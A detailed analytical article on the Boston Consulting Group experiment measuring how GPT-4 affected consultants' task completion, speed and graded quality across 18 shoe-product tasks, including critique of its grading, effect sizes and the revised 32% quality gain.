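# How GPT-4 changed consultants' output, speed and quality on 18 tasks in the Boston Consulting Group experiment

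## The experiment and its 18 tasks

In May and June 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, ran a randomised experiment to measure how GPT-4 changed its consultants' work. GPT-4, an OpenAI program that writes text in answer to typed requests, was then the most capable large language model available. The consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished about 12% more of the tasks than those without it, reached the last task about 25% sooner, and gave answers that graders rated about 32% higher. The gain in quality was first reported as more than 40% and later revised to 32%.

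Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave the higher figure in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a Harvard Business School working paper. The lower figure comes from the peer-reviewed version, published under the same main title in *Organization Science* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The completion and time figures are the same in both.

### Who ran it

Nine people wrote the study. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Business School, is the first author, and Edward McFowland III, an assistant professor there, is the second. According to the statement of contributions in the 2026 article, Dell'Acqua and the Harvard professor Karim Lakhani set up the collaboration, designed the experiment and led the analyses. McFowland helped construct the variables and contributed to all the analyses. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School worked on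 the design and the training in prompting, and Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School and Katherine Kellogg of MIT led the qualitative research. The other three authors, Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and François Candelon, worked at BCG. Rajendran and Candelon have since moved to other companies, according to the author notes in the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

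BCG supplied the participants, and its senior staff designed the tasks. The GPT-4 tool ran on BCG's platform, and the company collected the data before passing them to the authors for analysis. In *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (2023), an account for business readers, BCG calls the study "our experiment" and describes the academics as giving input on the design. Lakhani also advised the firm on AI strategy, which the authors disclosed in the 2023 working paper. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, though it publicised the harm the experiment found as prominently as the benefit.

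### The jagged frontier

The "jagged technological frontier" of the title refers to an uneven boundary between tasks where AI help improves people's work and tasks that look about as difficult but where the same help makes the work worse.

Mollick illustrated the idea in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a September 2023 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked readers to imagine a fortress wall whose towers jut out into the countryside in some places and which folds back towards the castle in others. A task's distance from the centre represents its difficulty, and the AI can do the tasks inside the wall. Two equally difficult tasks may lie on opposite sides of the wall, and nobody can see where it runs. In his example, GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but repeatedly got the length wrong when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words, because it processes text in tokens, which are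 chunks that do not match up with words. A new user would have little reason to expect this difference.

The authors changed their definition of the frontier slightly between the two versions. In 2023 they mostly described it by what the AI could do, but in 2026 they define it by whether people do better or worse with the AI's help. The two definitions can classify the same task differently, because a tool that gets a task wrong by itself may still help a person who checks its output. Under either definition, the frontier is specific to a model and a time. The authors point out that a new release can move a task inside it, so "inside the frontier" in this experiment means inside it for GPT-4 in the spring of 2023.

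To test the effect of using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities, the team gave a separate 373 consultants a business case designed to elicit a wrong answer from it. The consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictitious company which of its three brands to invest in. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. In the control group, which worked without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given some training in its use. The difference between the two AI groups is less certain than the difference between either of them and the control group, because it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

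### From volunteers to three groups

BCG's global chief executive emailed consultants around the world, inviting them to take part. In response, 852 people filled in an enrolment survey, which covered their background and included short personality tests. About a month later they were invited to the experiment itself, which took five hours, and 758 of them (89%) finished it. That was about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. BCG describes them as junior staff with up to four years' work experience on average. Because they volunteered, they may have been more curious about AI than the colleagues who ignored the email. "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" also cautions that more experienced managers might have responded differently.

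The researchers assigned 385 of the 758 consultants to the 18 shoe tasks and the other 373 to the business case. Within each set of tasks, they divided people at random among three conditions. They stratified the randomisation, sorting people by gender, office location, time at BCG, openness to innovation and whether they were native English speakers, then drawing lots within each category so that every condition had a similar mix.

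For the shoe tasks the groups looked like this:

| Group | Consultants | Help on the main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 130 | None |
| GPT only | 129 | GPT-4, with no instruction in its use |
| GPT + overview | 126 | GPT-4, with short videos and documents on how to prompt it |

The groups were fairly similar in makeup. Native English speakers made up 57% or 58% of each group. Women made up 34% of the control group and the GPT only group, and 27% of the GPT + overview group. None of the differences tested, including this one, was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The groups were also nearly equal in size, which suggests that people did not drop out of one condition much more often than another. Uneven dropout would have weakened the randomisation.

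Everyone in the three groups then went through the same sequence:

1. **Assessment task, 30 minutes, no AI.** The consultants imagined that they worked for a beverage company and answered five questions about a new drink. They had to come up with at least ten ideas, pick the best, describe a prototype, list the steps to a launch, and choose a name. The first five shoe tasks repeat these questions almost word for word, so the assessment measured each person's skill at very similar work.
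2. **Training, for GPT + overview only.** By BCG's account this lasted about 30 minutes. Participants heard about good practice in prompting, saw an example, and then tried GPT-4 on the assessment task they had just finished.
3. **Main tasks, 90 minutes.** Everyone worked on the new shoe, and nobody could leave before the time was up.

The two AI groups had access to GPT-4 through a platform that worked much like ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, and recorded every prompt and reply. Everyone in these groups had GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, on default settings. Because 97.6% of the people with access used the tool at least once during the main tasks, comparing the groups with and without access is close to comparing people who used GPT-4 with people who did not.

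The rewards gave participants a reason to do good work within the 90 minutes, but no particular reason to hurry. Everyone who made an honest effort received an "office contribution" recognition that counted towards the annual bonus, but the bottom 5% of performers lost it. BCG named the top 20% to their supervisors, which could help their bonus and promotion, and the top 5% also got a small gift. A senior head of office at BCG said this resembled the firm's normal appraisals, in which the hours a consultant spends do not count as long as the work is on time.

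### Eighteen questions about one shoe

For the main tasks the consultants imagined themselves in the new-products unit of a footwear company. Their boss wanted an idea to present at the next managers' meeting. In order, they had to:

1. generate at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at an underserved market or sport;
2. pick the best idea and explain why;
3. describe a prototype vividly in three or four sentences;
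4. list the steps needed to launch the product;
5. consider at least four names and explain the one they picked;
6. divide the footwear market into segments by type of user;
7. name up to three segments to consider first;
8. list the presumed needs of each segment;
9. decide which segment mattered most;
10. write a marketing slogan for each segment;
11. suggest three ways to test whether the slogan worked;
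12. write the boss a 500-word memo on their findings;
13. describe the people they would invite to a focus group;
14. suggest five questions to put to that focus group;
15. list possible competitors;
16. write an inspirational memo telling employees why the product would win;
17. write marketing copy for a press release;
18. outline an article of about 2,500 words, in the style of *Harvard Business Review*, that would guide others in the industry through the whole process.

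"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" sorts the 18 tasks into four types. Task 1, a list of ideas, tests creativity; task 6, on market segments, tests analysis; task 16, a memo to employees, tests persuasion; and task 17, a press release, tests writing.

The 18 tasks are probably best understood as parts of one footwear project, so they provide fewer separate pieces of evidence than their number may suggest. They follow a single product from first idea to launch, and most of the later answers build on the choice made in task 2. The tasks also vary greatly in size, from a few sentences to a full memo or an outline for a long article.

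An executive at a large footwear company told the researchers that the tasks matched the company's process from idea to launch almost exactly. The only missing step was checking how the new shoe would fit with existing lines, and the fictional company had none. A senior managing director and partner at BCG called the tasks for both halves of the experiment "very much in line with part of the daily activities" of consultants. The researchers also surveyed 11 BCG managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the underlying skills mattered for hiring and promotion. BCG's managers were judging tasks that the firm's own people designed, but they supervise such work. The researchers accept that the tasks leave out some of the job's complexity.

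The team revised the tasks over several rounds of testing on GPT-4 before the experiment, so they were not a random sample of what consultants do. Tasks counted as inside the frontier if GPT-4 could produce useful, high-quality output for a consulting client from straightforward prompts. BCG says the product work was "designed to play to GPT-4's strengths", which affects how far the gains carry over to other work. The team pretested the business case with the opposite aim, to make GPT-4's first answer wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had struggled to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat the AI.

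The authors preregistered the experiment by filing their plan with a public registry, the Open Science Framework, so that they could not quietly change it to suit the results. The plan set out the experiment's structure, the three conditions, the outcomes to measure and the main methods of analysis. The authors acknowledge in a note in the 2026 article that the plan did not include the "jagged frontier" framing or a detailed description of the tasks. The comparison between people with and without GPT-4 was therefore planned in advance, but nobody can use the registration to check which tasks the team tried and discarded during the pretests.

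## How many tasks were finished, and how fast

Two of the experiment's results do not depend on anyone's opinion of how good an answer was. Completion is the share of the 18 tasks that a consultant finished in the 90 minutes. Time is the number of seconds a consultant took to reach the last task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives the averages behind this table, which adds conversions into tasks and minutes:

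| Group | Tasks finished | Out of 18 | Time to reach task 18 | Minutes left for task 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 82.4% | 14.8 | 5,023 seconds (83.7 minutes) | 6.3 |
| GPT only | 91.4% | 16.5 | 3,635 seconds (60.6 minutes) | 29.4 |
| GPT + overview | 93.5% | 16.8 | 3,894 seconds (64.9 minutes) | 25.1 |

### Tasks finished

The control group finished 82.4% of the tasks. The GPT + overview group finished 11.1 percentage points more, and the GPT only group finished 9.0 points more. The average gain was 10.05 points, or about 1.8 more tasks per person. Dividing that gain by the control group's 82.4% gives the headline figure of 12.2%.

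The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the gain in tasks completed as 12.5% in one passage and 12.2% elsewhere, but its completion rates give 12.2%.

The authors count the tasks that people "successfully completed", but they do not define success. It probably means little more than having written an answer. They had 6,127 individual answers to check for spelling and grammar, which is 88.4% of the 6,930 that 385 people could have given and close to the 89.0% implied by the completion rates. If any answer counts, a hurried sentence counts as much as a careful page, and GPT-4 makes it easy to produce an answer.

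Another reason a task count is a rough measure of work is that a slogan and a 500-word memo each count as one. The authors do not report which tasks people missed. If the consultants worked through the list in order, the control group mostly missed tasks near the end, where several call for long pieces of writing. The extra 1.8 tasks may then have involved more work than 1.8 average tasks.

The experiment also had only 18 tasks, which limited how large the gain could be. Consultants in the control group left an average of just 3.2 tasks undone, so the gain could not have exceeded 21.4% even if every AI user had finished all 18. Someone who could finish every task unaided could not improve on this measure, however much time GPT-4 saved them. The gain would probably have been larger than 12.2% with thirty tasks and close to zero with ten.

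### Time to reach the last task

Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes (5,400 seconds). According to the 2023 version, the researchers fixed the session length to focus the analysis on differences in quality rather than time savings. They made task 18, the article outline, especially long so that it would fill whatever time remained. They still recorded how long each person took to reach task 18, so "time" in the results covers only the first 17 tasks.

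The control group took 5,023 seconds to reach task 18. The GPT + overview group took 1,129 fewer seconds (18.8 minutes, or 22.5%), and the GPT only group took 1,388 fewer (23.1 minutes, or 27.6%). The average of the two reductions is 1,259 seconds (about 21 minutes, or 25.1%).

The control group spent about 4.9 minutes on each of the first 17 tasks, and the AI users spent about 3.7 minutes. The AI users therefore took about 25% less time per task, which means they worked about 33% faster, because someone who does 100 minutes of work in 75 minutes is working at 100 / 75 = 1.33 times the original pace. The authors write both that people completed tasks "25.1% more quickly" and that AI increased speed "by more than 25%". Readers could easily take either phrase to mean that the pace rose by a quarter.

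AI users could spend the time they saved on the article outline. On average, they reached it with 25 to 29 minutes left, compared with about six for the control group, so they had at least four times as long to work on it. The authors do not report how much of that time participants used.

### People who ran out of time

Many consultants in the control group probably ran out of time before they saw task 18, the outline. On average, they completed 82.4% of the tasks. If each had left only the outline unfinished, the average would have been 94.4%, or 17 tasks out of 18. Some of the difference could come from people who skipped earlier questions.

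The authors do not explain, in the article or its online appendix, what time they entered for consultants who never reached the last task. Their analysis of time includes all 385 consultants, so they did not drop these people. The simplest guess is that they entered the full 5,400 seconds.

If so, the 25.1% saving is probably an underestimate. A consultant still on task 15 when the session ended would have needed more than 5,400 seconds to reach task 18, but 5,400 is the longest time that could be recorded. Entering an earlier time, such as when they submitted their last answer, would make the error worse. This should affect the control group more than the AI groups, because its members left more tasks undone.

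Suppose, for illustration, that half of the control group would have needed another ten minutes to reach task 18, and every AI user reached it in time. The control group's true average would then be 5,323 seconds, and the time saved with AI would be 29% instead of 25%. The real correction cannot be calculated because the published figures do not include how many people ran out of time.

### Why the two gains do not multiply

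AI users completed 12.2% more tasks per 90-minute session, which is already a rate of output. Multiplying this gain by the gain in speed (1.122 × 1.335 = 1.50) would wrongly suggest that they got about 50% more done. Both figures describe the same 90 minutes, and AI users probably finished more tasks mainly because they got through the early ones faster, so multiplying counts the same saved minutes twice.

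Consultants using GPT-4 worked 33% faster but finished only 12% more tasks, and much of the gap is due to there being only 18 tasks to do. The control group finished 14.8 tasks on average, and at a pace 33% higher a consultant would have finished 19.8. This calculation treats all the tasks as equally long, which they were not. Still, the time figure is probably the better guide to how much GPT-4 sped up this kind of work, because the completion figure depends so heavily on how many tasks the researchers set.

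### How well the figures hold up

Even with random assignment, chance could have put more of the fast workers in the AI groups. To check for this, the authors first adjusted the results for background traits like those used to stratify the randomisation, and for the quality of each person's work on the assessment task. They then added how much of the assessment task the person had completed, or how quickly, along with seven survey answers about AI. These covered how often people used ChatGPT, how familiar they were with prompting and whether they thought AI could automate their job.

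The adjustments make little difference. With all of them applied, the average gain in completion falls from 12.2% to 11.3% and the average time saving from 25.1% to 24.4%.

People who worked faster on the assessment task also tended to work faster on the main tasks. Each extra minute someone took to reach the last assessment question was associated with about a minute and a half more on the main tasks. People whose assessment answers earned higher grades did not finish noticeably more of the main tasks, and they were not noticeably faster or slower once the authors adjusted for speed on the assessment.

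The sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gains, but it leaves their exact size uncertain. The published standard errors imply these 95% confidence intervals for the differences from the control group:

| Group | Extra tasks finished | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT only | 5 to 13 percentage points | 18 to 28 minutes |
| GPT + overview | 7 to 15 percentage points | 14 to 23 minutes |

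All four differences remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard of evidence when researchers run many tests.

The intervals for the two AI groups overlap a good deal. The GPT + overview group finished slightly more tasks, and the GPT only group reached the last task about four minutes sooner. If the training had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 28% of the time for completion and 14% for speed. The results therefore give no good reason to think that prompt training made people slower or more likely to finish.

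### The printed effect sizes

The 2026 article also expresses the gains as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For time, d is 1.68 for the GPT only group and 1.37 for the GPT + overview group. Cohen's d normally pools the standard deviations of the two groups being compared, but the authors used only the control group's, which was 827 seconds (1,388 / 827 = 1.68 and 1,129 / 827 = 1.37). This produced larger numbers than the usual method would.

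The choice of standard deviation matters because times varied much more among AI users than in the control group. The standard deviation was 1,494 seconds in the GPT only group and 1,281 in the GPT + overview group. Pooling each with the control group's standard deviation lowers the effect sizes to about 1.15 and 1.05, both still above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. Completion varied by similar amounts across the groups, so pooling would raise the printed effect sizes only slightly, from 0.53 to about 0.55 and from 0.65 to about 0.69.

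The time limit probably explains part of the control group's small spread. The group's average time was only about six minutes short of the full session, so slow and very slow workers would have had similar recorded times. AI users' times had more room to vary, and in the GPT only group, the range within one standard deviation of the average was about 36 to 85 minutes. Some people must have finished the first 17 tasks quickly while others needed nearly the whole session, so any one consultant's saving could be far from the average of 21 minutes.

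### Speed without a reward for speed

BCG rewards good work within a deadline rather than speed, so *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cautions that the results apply most directly to workplaces with similar priorities. The effects could differ substantially where faster work earns more money, as in piecework, or where managers track the length of customer calls, though it is hard to predict in which direction. AI users might have saved more time if they could have gone home early, but people without AI would have had the same reason to speed up.

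The business case that the other 373 consultants worked on offers a partial comparison. They had up to 60 minutes but could submit their answer whenever they were ready. The control group took 2,260 seconds on average, or just under 38 minutes, so the time limit probably distorted these figures less. The GPT only group took 18% less time and the GPT + overview group 30% less. These savings are broadly in line with those on the shoe tasks, but this time the group with training was faster than the GPT only group, and the difference was statistically significant. Both AI groups also chose the wrong brand more often than the control group, so they may have needed some of the time they saved to check GPT-4's analysis.

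## How quality was graded, and how large the gain was

The researchers could time the consultants, but they needed people to judge the quality of the work because a slogan or a memo has no single correct answer. These judgements were the experiment's main outcome.

### The grading procedure

For the 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the researchers hired ten MBA students from a leading business school. Three of them independently graded each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the three grades for each answer, then averaged those results across each consultant's answers to get a quality score. The graders did not know which group an answer came from and had no time limit.

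Each grader worked on a particular set of questions and probably marked every consultant's answers to them. If so, a harsh grader would have lowered all three groups' scores about equally.

Graders used one of four short rubrics, depending on whether a question tested creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness. Their instructions were to judge the quality of an answer and ignore its length. The creativity rubric had five bands:

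| Grade | What it meant for creativity |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Derivative ideas with no fresh thinking |
| 3–4 | "Shows some original thought, but primarily builds upon existing ideas" |
| 5–6 | Some clearly novel ideas |
| 7–8 | Highly original ideas that challenge the norm |
| 9–10 | Exceptional ideas that could change how people think or work |

The other rubrics had the same five bands. For analytical thinking, a 3 or 4 meant superficial or incorrect analysis, and a 5 or 6 meant adequate analysis with some missed opportunities.

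The control group averaged 4.37, the GPT only group 5.68 and the GPT + overview group 5.86. GPT-4 raised the average by about two-thirds to three-quarters of a band, to around the middle of the scale. Under the rubrics, the typical AI-assisted answer was adequate but far from excellent.

Graders skipped blank answers, so a consultant's score covers only the questions that person answered. This probably understates the gain, because the control group left more blanks. If every blank had received the lowest grade, 1, the control group would have averaged about 3.8 and the AI groups about 5.3 and 5.5, gains of roughly 40% and 47%.

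Skipping blanks also means the control group's scores cover a slightly different mix of tasks. This cannot explain the gap, because separate analyses of each of the 18 questions gave consistent results.

### How far the graders agreed

Graders often disagreed about individual answers. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in grades that comes from real differences between answers, rather than from differences between graders or chance. It averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 across questions.

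The authors prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which was 0.81. They weighted it to penalize large disagreements much more than small ones. On a ten-point scale, two graders who differ by three points still get 89% of the credit for full agreement, which helps to explain the high figure.

The researchers attribute the low intraclass correlation to differences in harshness, since graders' average marks ranged from 4.0 to 7.1. But harshness can only be part of the reason, because Kendall's tau, which depends only on how graders rank the answers, was also low, at 0.38. Leaving ties aside, this means two graders comparing the same pair of answers would agree on the better one about 69% of the time.

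Such disagreement makes a single grade unreliable, but it affects a comparison of groups much less. The graders marked more than 6,000 answers, and over that many, errors that favour neither group largely cancel out. A preference shared by all the graders would still bias the comparison. For example, if they all gave fluent, well-organised prose higher grades than its content deserved, they could agree perfectly and still overstate the gain.

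### From 40% to 32%

The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a different grading process, with two graders per answer who were "from BCG, or MBA students at a top program". The average scores from the two versions are:

| Group | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 4.10 | 4.37 |
| GPT only | 5.66 (1.56 points or 38% higher) | 5.68 (1.31 points or 29.9% higher) |
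| GPT + overview | 5.85 (1.75 points or 42.5% higher) | 5.86 (1.48 points or 33.9% higher) |

The headline figures are averages of the gains in the two AI groups: just over 40% in 2023 and 32% in 2026.

The authors give no reason for the change. The 2026 article reports a 32% gain in its results, but its abstract says only that quality "significantly improved", while the 2023 abstract said "more than 40%". The Digital Data Design Institute's 2026 retrospective on the study also gives 32% and does not mention the earlier figure.

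The human grades changed between the two versions, but the consultants' answers almost certainly stayed the same. The results for completion and time are identical in both, and so are the gains measured with GPT-4 as an additional grader.

Nearly all of the change was in the control group, whose average rose by 0.28 points between the versions, while the averages of the two AI groups rose by no more than 0.03. The later graders scored unaided work higher than the earlier graders had, but scored AI-assisted work almost the same. The BCG graders may have been stricter with unaided work than the MBA students were, or the difference may have come from the individual graders, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

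The change also shows a limit of the study's margins of error. In the 2026 version, the 95% confidence intervals for the gains are 1.18 to 1.44 points for GPT only and 1.36 to 1.60 points for GPT + overview. Both 2023 estimates are above these ranges. The intervals account for chance differences between the consultants in each group but not for the choice of graders, which moved the result by about a quarter of a point.

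### Why points are a better guide than percentages

A percentage gain depends on where the grading scale starts, which is arbitrary. If the graders had used a scale from 0 to 9 and given every answer exactly one point less, the gap between the groups would be the same, but the control group's average would be 3.37 and the gains would be 44% and 39%. The average gain would be back above 40%, even though neither the work nor the graders' opinion of it had changed.

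GPT-4's grades show the same problem. The researchers told it to act as a writing professor and "a harsh grader", and to reply with only a score from 1 to 10. It still gave the control group an average of 7.1, far above the human average. It rated the GPT + overview group 1.35 points higher and the GPT only group 1.22 points higher, close to the gaps in the MBA students' grades. As percentages, though, these gains are only 19% and 17%.

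GPT-4's scores are a weak check on the human graders, because it was grading work it had helped to write and may have scored its own style higher.

The same grades can give different percentage gains, depending on how they are averaged. The 2023 paper also estimated the gain on each of the 18 questions separately. In the human grades, the average gain was 1.69 points, close to the main result, but the paper reported it as 46.6%. That figure is probably the average of the 18 percentage gains, which gives extra weight to questions on which the control group scored low.

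Ranking the consultants avoids the problem, since it requires no assumption about where the scale begins or what a point is worth. The 2026 article reports a rank-biserial correlation, which is the share of pairs in which the AI user scored higher minus the share in which the control participant did. It was 0.963 for GPT + overview and 0.869 for GPT only. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts these into probabilities:

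- A randomly chosen member of the GPT + overview group outscored a randomly chosen member of the control group about 98% of the time.
- A randomly chosen member of the GPT only group did so about 93% of the time.

The groups therefore hardly overlapped, which the 32% figure does not show. But these probabilities compare people's averages over many answers, and averaging removes much of the luck in any one grade, so the advantage was smaller for single answers. The paper's analysis of individual answers implies that grades within a group had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the grades roughly followed a bell curve, an AI user's answer would have beaten a control participant's about 80% of the time.

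### What the prompting overview added

Consultants who received the prompting overview scored 0.17 points higher than those who had GPT-4 alone. If the overview had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. GPT-4 alone produced almost 90% of the gain that consultants achieved with both, though the authors say the difference "underscores the importance of the added overview".

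The evidence for the extra benefit is also fairly thin. With GPT-4's grades, the difference between the two AI groups was only just significant at the usual 5% level. When footwear-design graders later marked the same answers, the difference fell just short of that level in two of three analyses. The overview probably helped a little with these tasks, but according to the 2023 version, it also led people to copy more of GPT-4's text.

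### Spelling, task types and the design graders

Better spelling is an obvious way for an AI tool to raise grades without improving the ideas. The authors ran every answer through LanguageTool, an open-source spelling and grammar checker. It found no errors in about 74% of answers from the GPT + overview group and 73% from the GPT only group, compared with 50% from the control group. Adjusting for the number of errors per word lowered the gains by only about 5%, from 1.51 to 1.44 points and from 1.36 to 1.29. (The starting figures differ slightly from the main results because this analysis treats each answer separately.)

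Adjusting for the total number of errors made the gains slightly larger, because answers with more errors tended to receive higher grades. The likely explanation is that longer answers contained more errors and also scored higher. Graders may have rewarded length despite their instructions, or the longer answers may have been better. The paper does not report results adjusted for length.

Separate analyses of the creativity, analytical thinking, writing and persuasiveness tasks each found a large, statistically significant gain in quality.

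The researchers also recruited graders with experience in footwear for two separate exercises. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* calls these graders design experts, though they were students of product or industrial design at top programmes.

In the first, five of them rated the shoe ideas from task 1. The researchers split each consultant's list into single ideas, removed anything that identified the author, and shuffled them. Each idea received four grades for creativity alone, and the graders were told to disregard spelling and grammar. They did not know that AI had helped with some of the ideas. The control group's ideas averaged 4.04. The GPT + overview group's ideas scored 0.57 points higher (14%), and the GPT only group's scored 0.47 points higher (11.7%).

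In the second exercise, three of the five graded the answers to all 18 tasks, and nearly every answer received two grades. They gave the control group an average of 4.50. The GPT + overview group scored 1.75 points higher (about 39%), and the GPT only group scored 1.61 points higher (about 36%). These gains are larger than those from the MBA students and close to the 2023 results.

Graders from the same small pool saw a gain about three times as large in the full set of answers, so their knowledge of footwear does not explain why single ideas gained so little. According to the paper, the first exercise considered only creativity from a designer's perspective, not matters such as whether an idea would work as a business.

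Other explanations are plausible, but they are untested inferences. An MBA student grading task 1 saw a whole list, and may have given credit for its range, its layout and how carefully it explained each idea. Splitting up the list removes most of those advantages. The ideas of AI users also resembled one another more than those of the control group, so a grader who read thousands of ideas in random order may have found a shoe idea less creative after seeing several like it. Or GPT-4 may have helped less with inventing products than with writing about them.

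The design students' grades for the complete task 1 lists could help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not report them separately. A large gain on the lists would suggest that presentation or range mattered, while a small one would suggest that GPT-4 helped less with task 1 than with the other 17.

### Whether polish misled the graders

The authors conclude that the agreement between different kinds of graders is "strong evidence against systematic evaluator bias" and against the idea that AI-generated text fooled the graders. The regrading does show that the gain did not depend on the tastes of ten particular MBA students, and that it did not disappear when people with more relevant knowledge read the answers. But many kinds of readers share a preference for confident, tidy writing, and comparing groups of readers cannot detect it.

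The business case given to the other 373 consultants offers a more direct test, because one of its possible recommendations was correct. Two sets of graders, one of business school students and one of BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment, rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each memo was on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers did not tell them which brand was the right recommendation, and whether each consultant chose it was scored separately.

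The control group's memos averaged 5.86. The GPT + overview group's memos scored 1.47 points higher and the GPT only group's scored 1.05 points higher, even though both GPT groups chose the wrong brand more often.

The pattern also held among the 105 people who recommended the wrong brand. In this subset, the control group averaged 5.33. After adjustment for background and performance on an earlier exercise, memos from the GPT + overview group scored 1.45 points higher and those from the GPT only group 1.78 points higher. That puts the wrong memos written with AI at roughly 6.8 and 7.1, above the average of 5.95 for correct memos written without it.

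The size of this effect is very uncertain. Only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, and the 95% confidence interval for the GPT + overview group runs from almost zero to nearly 3 points. The comparison is also no longer properly randomized. People who chose the wrong brand without GPT-4 may have been weaker consultants than those who chose it because of GPT-4, and weaker consultants might write worse memos anyway.

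These graders' job was to assess the argument, not the answer, so strictly speaking they were not fooled. Still, their ratings show that GPT-4 could make a memo more convincing without making its conclusion right. Apparently recognising this distinction, the researchers changed the measure's name from "recommendation quality" in 2023 to "subjective coherence quality" in 2026. They kept the name "quality" for the shoe tasks, where graders had no correct answer to check against either.

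How much this matters depends on the task. A press release or an inspirational memo is meant to persuade, so polish is part of its quality. But a market segmentation or a list of competitors can read well and still be wrong, and a grader who didn't know the industry well could miss the mistakes. The design students knew about footwear, so they may have caught some of them, but they had trained in design, not market analysis.

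The paper's discussion section acknowledges that subjective grades "may contain evaluation bias" and calls this a key limitation. A stronger test would compare the grades with evidence from outside the text, such as whether customers wanted to buy the shoes or whether the market segments matched real sales. The paper reports no such measure.

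## Where the gain came from, and how far it carries

Graders preferred the work of consultants who used GPT-4, but the grades do not show how much the consultants themselves contributed. The logs of their sessions with GPT-4 offer some evidence. In an appendix, the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* compares the answers consultants submitted with the text GPT-4 had written for them.

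### How much of GPT-4's text people kept

The authors called their measure retainment. For each answer, they found the most similar reply that GPT-4 had given that person at any point in the session. They then counted the fewest single-character edits that would turn one text into the other. An edit means adding, deleting or replacing a character, or swapping two neighbouring ones. The formula is:

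retainment = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

An exact copy scores 1, and an answer that changes every character scores 0. Suppose GPT-4 suggests the slogan "Made for mud" and the consultant submits "Made for ice". Three of the 12 characters differ, so retainment is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, even though the edit changed the slogan's meaning.

The most common average across a person's answers was about 0.87. At that level, someone submitting 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) would have made about 130 character edits. The researchers concluded that participants were essentially copying and pasting.

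The true amount of copying may have been higher. "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" notes that the measure understates copying in answers that combine several replies. It also understates copying from long replies. If a consultant asked four questions at once and pasted a quarter of the reply as one answer, that answer would score only 0.25. But retainment measures wording, not ideas, so someone who typed in their own notes and asked GPT-4 to write them up would score close to 1.

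### Retainment and grades

People who kept more of GPT-4's text got higher grades. The authors fitted a straight line to the AI users' averages:

predicted grade = 7.55 + 1.21 × retainment

By this line, a person with a retainment of 0.9 would score about half a point more than a person with 0.5.

The appendix does not specify whether people or GPT-4 gave these grades, but they cannot be the human grades. A line fitted by ordinary regression passes through the average of the data, so the average grade must have been at least 7.55, while the human graders' averages for the two AI groups were 5.66 and 5.85. GPT-4's averages were about 8.4 and 8.6, which fit the line if average retainment was a little under 0.8. GPT-4 was therefore almost certainly grading text that it had largely written, and it gave the highest grades to the text that people had changed least. The paper treats the high intercept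 as a sign of the consultants' skill, but GPT-4's lenient grading is a more likely explanation.

Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) drew a stronger conclusion in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's account for business readers. They reported that each 10% departure from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking, and that people's attempts to improve the drafts made them worse. They advised companies to treat such output as a plausible final draft. They say they relied mainly on human grades, so this result may avoid the problem of GPT-4 grading its own text.

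The pattern still does not show that editing lowered the grades, because consultants were not randomly assigned to edit the text or leave it alone. They may have edited most when GPT-4 gave them a poor draft, which would explain both the edits and the low grade. The pattern also cannot hold over a wide range, because six drops of 17 points would take a person from the top of the ranking past the bottom.

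*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the working paper on the experiment, gives two possible explanations for high retainment, which means that people kept most of GPT-4's text in their answers. They could have stopped using their own judgment, or they could have prompted well, asking for revisions until the reply needed no more changes. The prompting overview raised retainment, which fits both explanations because it may have taught people to get better replies or made them trust the replies more. According to the paper, its analysis could not distinguish between the two.

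The researchers looked closely at how 244 consultants worked with GPT-4 on the business case. Some, whom they called Centaurs, divided the work, for example by doing the analysis themselves and having GPT-4 draft the memo. Others, called Cyborgs, went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout, questioning its output and asking for changes. A similar analysis of the shoe tasks could help separate careful prompting from simple pasting, but the main text of the 2026 version does not include one. It also leaves out retainment.

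### GPT-4 without a consultant

The experiment had no group of answers written by GPT-4 alone and graded alongside the others. Without one, the consultants' own contribution is unknown.

In the 2026 grades, the control group averaged 4.37 and the AI users about 5.8. The reported gain of 32% doesn't show whether the consultants improved GPT-4's answers. If GPT-4 alone would have scored 5.2, they added 0.6 points. If it would have scored 5.8, they added nothing, and if 6.2, they made its answers worse.

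The consultants' own contribution seems more likely to have been small than large. Most of them kept most of GPT-4's wording, and the tasks had passed a pretest in which simple prompts produced good output. But the consultants may have helped in ways that retainment does not capture, such as by choosing which of ten shoe ideas to develop.

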